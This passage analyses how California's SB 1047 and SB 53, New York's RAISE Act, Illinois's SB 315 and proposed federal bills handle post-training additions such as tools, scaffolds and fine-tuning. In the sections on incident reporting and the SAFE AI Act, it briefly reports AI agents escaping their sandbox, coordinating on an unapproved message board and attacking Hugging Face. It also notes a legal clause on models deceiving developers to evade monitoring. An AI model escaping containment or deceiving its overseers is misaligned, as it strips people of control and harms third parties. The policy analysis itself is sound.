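A capability also counted if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model. The developer also had to allow for "a reasonable margin for safety and the possibility of posttraining modifications". In the earlier example, a model scored 35% on a test with a danger threshold of 50%, and its developer expected better elicitation and new tools to add 18 points. That developer could not have made the determination, even though the model was below the threshold when tested.

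Making the determination before training would have been very hard, because the developer would have had to forecast the abilities of a model that did not exist yet and then guess what experts could add to it. METR's 2024 experiment could not establish whether better scaffolds added nothing or 16 points, even for models already on sale.

A developer that could not make the determination could still go ahead under stricter rules. It had to be able to shut the model down, follow a written safety protocol and test the model after training. Before release, it had to add safeguards and place reasonable requirements on anyone who built a derivative. It could not release the model if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone would use it or a derivative to cause one of the listed harms.

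### The later drafts

In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption for models that passed this determination, so the developer of every covered model would have had to assess it and add safeguards. The explicit safety margin did not survive either. In the late text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers had to take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks, and several duties still concerned later additions:

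- The safety protocol had to describe in detail how the developer's tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications.
- It also had to cover the possibility that someone would use the model itself to modify models or create new ones.
- The developer had to protect the copies it controlled against unsafe modification.
- It had to assess the model before using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, which included ordinary work inside the company.
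- It had to re-evaluate its procedures and safeguards every year, with an annual outside audit from 2026.

The late text separated derivatives from new models by cost as well as computation. Fine-tuning produced a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The drafters applied the same $10 million threshold to the definition of a fine-tuned derivative, probably by mistake. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a new model nor a fine-tuned derivative, and nearly all fine-tuning costs less than that.

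Another clause would have covered many of these copies, because it also counted a copy combined with other software as a derivative. The developer would have had to consider cheap fine-tuning in its tests anyway, since the bill's definition of post-training modification had no minimum cost.

### The case for the bill, the case against it, and the veto

The Assembly committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous". They applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and the risk assessments resembled what developers already claimed to do. The committee also said that the shutdown rule covered only copies the developer controlled, in response to open-source programmers who feared that the models they downloaded would contain a kill switch.

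Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed the bill. *More on SB 53*, from the policy newsletter Out of Control, later described the bill's rules on how companies build models as "vague and impossible to comply with".

A developer's responsibility for later additions depends largely on how much it can reasonably be expected to foresee. The developer knows its model best and is the only one who can test it before others change it. But it cannot know everything others will build, and it cannot stop them if it publishes the weights. The "reasonable care" standard was a compromise because it required effort rather than certainty, but it left companies unsure how much testing would be enough.

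Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for a narrower bill.

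### SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no standard for how well they must manage them.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. As in the EU, later training can therefore bring a model under the law, but connecting the model to a browser does not add to the count.

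A company that develops such a model must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also summarise in the report its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators, and it must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks.

### Is a new tool a substantial modification?

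SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides what counts. If a developer's framework lists new tools as a substantial modification, adding a browser requires a new report, because the law obliges the developer to follow its framework. If the framework lists only further training, the developer can probably add the browser without a new report.

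The law's wording mostly supports this narrow reading. The definition of deployment lists "modification" and "combination with other software" separately, so connecting a model to a tool may not count as modifying it. The rule for counting computation lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples of material modifications. California's legislators could also have reused SB 1047's definition, which explicitly covered tools, data and removed safeguards, but they did not. However, SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which a court might read broadly enough to include a scaffold.

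Under the EU's Code, the provider whose chat model scored 20% on hacking tasks in March and 41% with a browser and code execution in September must reassess the model before releasing those tools. In California, it might not owe a new report at that point, but other duties could apply later. A large developer must review its framework every year and normally sends the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months. It also must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, so it could break the law by repeating its March conclusions once it knew that the tools had made them wrong.

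Smaller developers have even more freedom because they don't have to publish a framework explaining what they count as a substantial modification. They must still publish a transparency report for a substantially modified model.

State officials have little power to decide what counts as a modification under California's law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts would have let the attorney general write rules on some of the law's main definitions. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology only recommends changes to the legislature each year. Those recommendations concern which models and developers the law covers, not what counts as a modification.

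### Changes made by somebody else

Before SB 53 passed, *More on SB 53* warned that the bill could hold a developer responsible for changes that someone else made anonymously to its open-weight model, even if the developer never heard of them. It proposed adding one sentence to make clear that such changes create no duty for the original developer. The enacted section on transparency reports does not include that sentence.

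His worry seems overstated, because a developer owes the report when it deploys the modified version, and it does not deploy a copy that a stranger publishes. More likely, nobody reports, because someone who downloads a model, removes its refusals and shares the result has used far too little computation to count as a frontier developer.

When a model is fine-tuned through the developer's own service, however, the developer may well owe a report, depending again on how it defines a substantial modification. If a bank supplies the training data and the developer trains and hosts the result, for example, the developer is making the modified version available.

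There can also be no responsible developer when two companies share the training. Suppose one trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. Together they pass the 10^26 threshold, but the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and neither company has used enough. A reader of the newsletter argued instead that anyone who fine-tunes a model inherits the computation of the original training run. That interpretation would close the gap, but it would also make any school that fine-tuned a leading model on homework questions a frontier developer.

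### Harm in combination with other software

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When other software is also involved, the harm counts only if the model itself materially contributed to it.

If an agent finds a flaw in a power company's network and writes the code to exploit it, the model has clearly contributed, even though a command line ran the code. If criminals use ordinary ransomware and ask a model only to translate the ransom note, the model probably has not contributed. Cases in between are harder, such as a model choosing which of 50 existing attack programs to run against each target. That choice takes little skill but could make the attack much faster.

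The definition covers cyberattacks by a model only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover an attack in which a criminal approves every step. It also excludes information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion applies to information from a single published paper, but arguably not to a plan that an agent assembled from 40 papers, because nobody had published the combination.

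### Which incidents developers must report

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that late amendments limited some kinds of incident to cases that cause actual harm. A theft of model weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury.

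It is unclear whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 would qualify. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. That leaves a clause covering models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and coordinated on an unapproved message board, but a company could dispute that this was deception. The clause exempts tests designed to bring out such behaviour, but the exemption might not cover OpenAI's test, which was meant to measure hacking.

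### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that negotiators removed the bill's requirement for independent audits after heavy lobbying. Like SB 53, the final law requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

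Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, brought back the audits by requiring large developers to have an independent auditor check each year whether they follow their own frameworks. The bill also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the law's starting dates.

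| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The three laws have nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so the uncertainty about new tools probably extends to all three states. An Illinois auditor could help with part of this uncertainty by checking whether a developer reassessed its model after adding tools, but only if the developer had promised to do so.

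John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) defends this kind of law on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument has some force for later additions. A legislator listing dangerous additions in 2024 would probably have included browsers and command lines, but not hundreds of agents sharing a message board.

Disclosure helps only if someone can check whether it is accurate. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list the level of detail in frameworks among the questions California still has to settle. A framework that promises a new report after "significant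 changes" would give an auditor or a court very little to enforce.

### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

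The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Its first version, introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte with the Democrat Lori Trahan and others, borrowed heavily from California. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it applied to models above 10^26 operations, counting "any subsequent substantial modification". It required a report for substantially modified models and an annual audit, covered decisions about internal use, and would have overridden some state rules. It also had SB 53's exclusion for harm in combination with other software, so it would have left the same questions unanswered in federal law as in California's. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

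Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Its effect on later additions depends largely on what an approval covers. If it covers a set of weights, a company could get approval for a chat model and add code execution the next day without further approval. If it covers a complete configuration, every new tool would need another decision, and the regulator might face thousands of decisions.

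Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

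These provisions suit agents better than a rule that applies only at release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and one of the models was unreleased. But a duty to test before internal use would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because it happened during a test. Liability might have done more to prevent it by giving OpenAI a stronger financial reason to isolate its experiments.

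The draft would also let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, require limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. A better scaffold could count towards the limit if CAISI measured capability by test scores, even though the weights had not changed, but it would not count if CAISI limited inputs such as training compute.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, but emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately. The White House is moving faster on safety audits. Its AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

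In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to go beyond audits by making independent evaluations mandatory and letting the government, not the companies, set the safety standards.

### Five ways to regulate additions

Legislators have tried five main approaches to later additions. The March 2024 version of SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU's rules combine them differently:

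| Approach | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with additions | Abilities count if outside experts could bring them out | No particular tests required | Tests must match likely attackers' skill and expected tools |
| Keep a safety margin | Required, no number | Not required | Required, no number |
| Retest after changes | Periodic review of safeguards | New report after a substantial modification, as large developers define it | New assessment before the provider releases a material change |
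| Place duties on modifiers | Through requirements set by the original developer | Only if they use enough computation themselves | Generally above one third of the original computation |
| Report incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within five days for a serious cyberattack |

Tests of a model with additions need a limit on the effort put into those additions. Experts with enough time and money could make almost any strong model dangerous, so the March draft's rule might have covered nearly all strong models. The EU's reference to likely attackers is more workable, but testers still have to guess who those attackers are and what they will build.

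A margin covers some of the gains that testers fail to predict. None of these laws sets its size, and a fixed number would be hard to justify because ten points mean different things on different tests. Legislators could instead require developers to publish their forecasts of later gains alongside the gains they actually measure. A company that repeatedly underestimated the gains would then have trouble defending a small margin.

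Retesting works best for changes the developer makes itself, but it can come too late when someone else publishes a powerful scaffold. A law could list the changes that require a new test, such as code execution, network access or a loosened filter. Such a list would be clearer than the phrase "substantially modified", but it would also catch many harmless changes and need regular updating.

Duties on modifiers would put responsibility on the person who made the change, but deciding which modifiers to cover is difficult. Computation thresholds miss changes that take little computation, while a low threshold would burden schools and banks and do little to stop criminals. A narrower rule could apply to anyone who publishes a copy of a leading model with its refusals removed, regardless of how much computation the removal took. It would affect few legitimate businesses, though some safety researchers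 use such copies, and anonymous publishers would be hard to find.

Incident reports can reveal dangerous combinations that no tester thought of, but only after something has gone wrong and the developer has noticed. If someone else runs a modified open-weight model on private computers, the developer may never find out. California keeps the reports out of its public records and, from 2027, will publish only an annual anonymised summary. The state may share individual reports with other government agencies, but another developer with the same weakness in its test environment might not learn of the problem for months.
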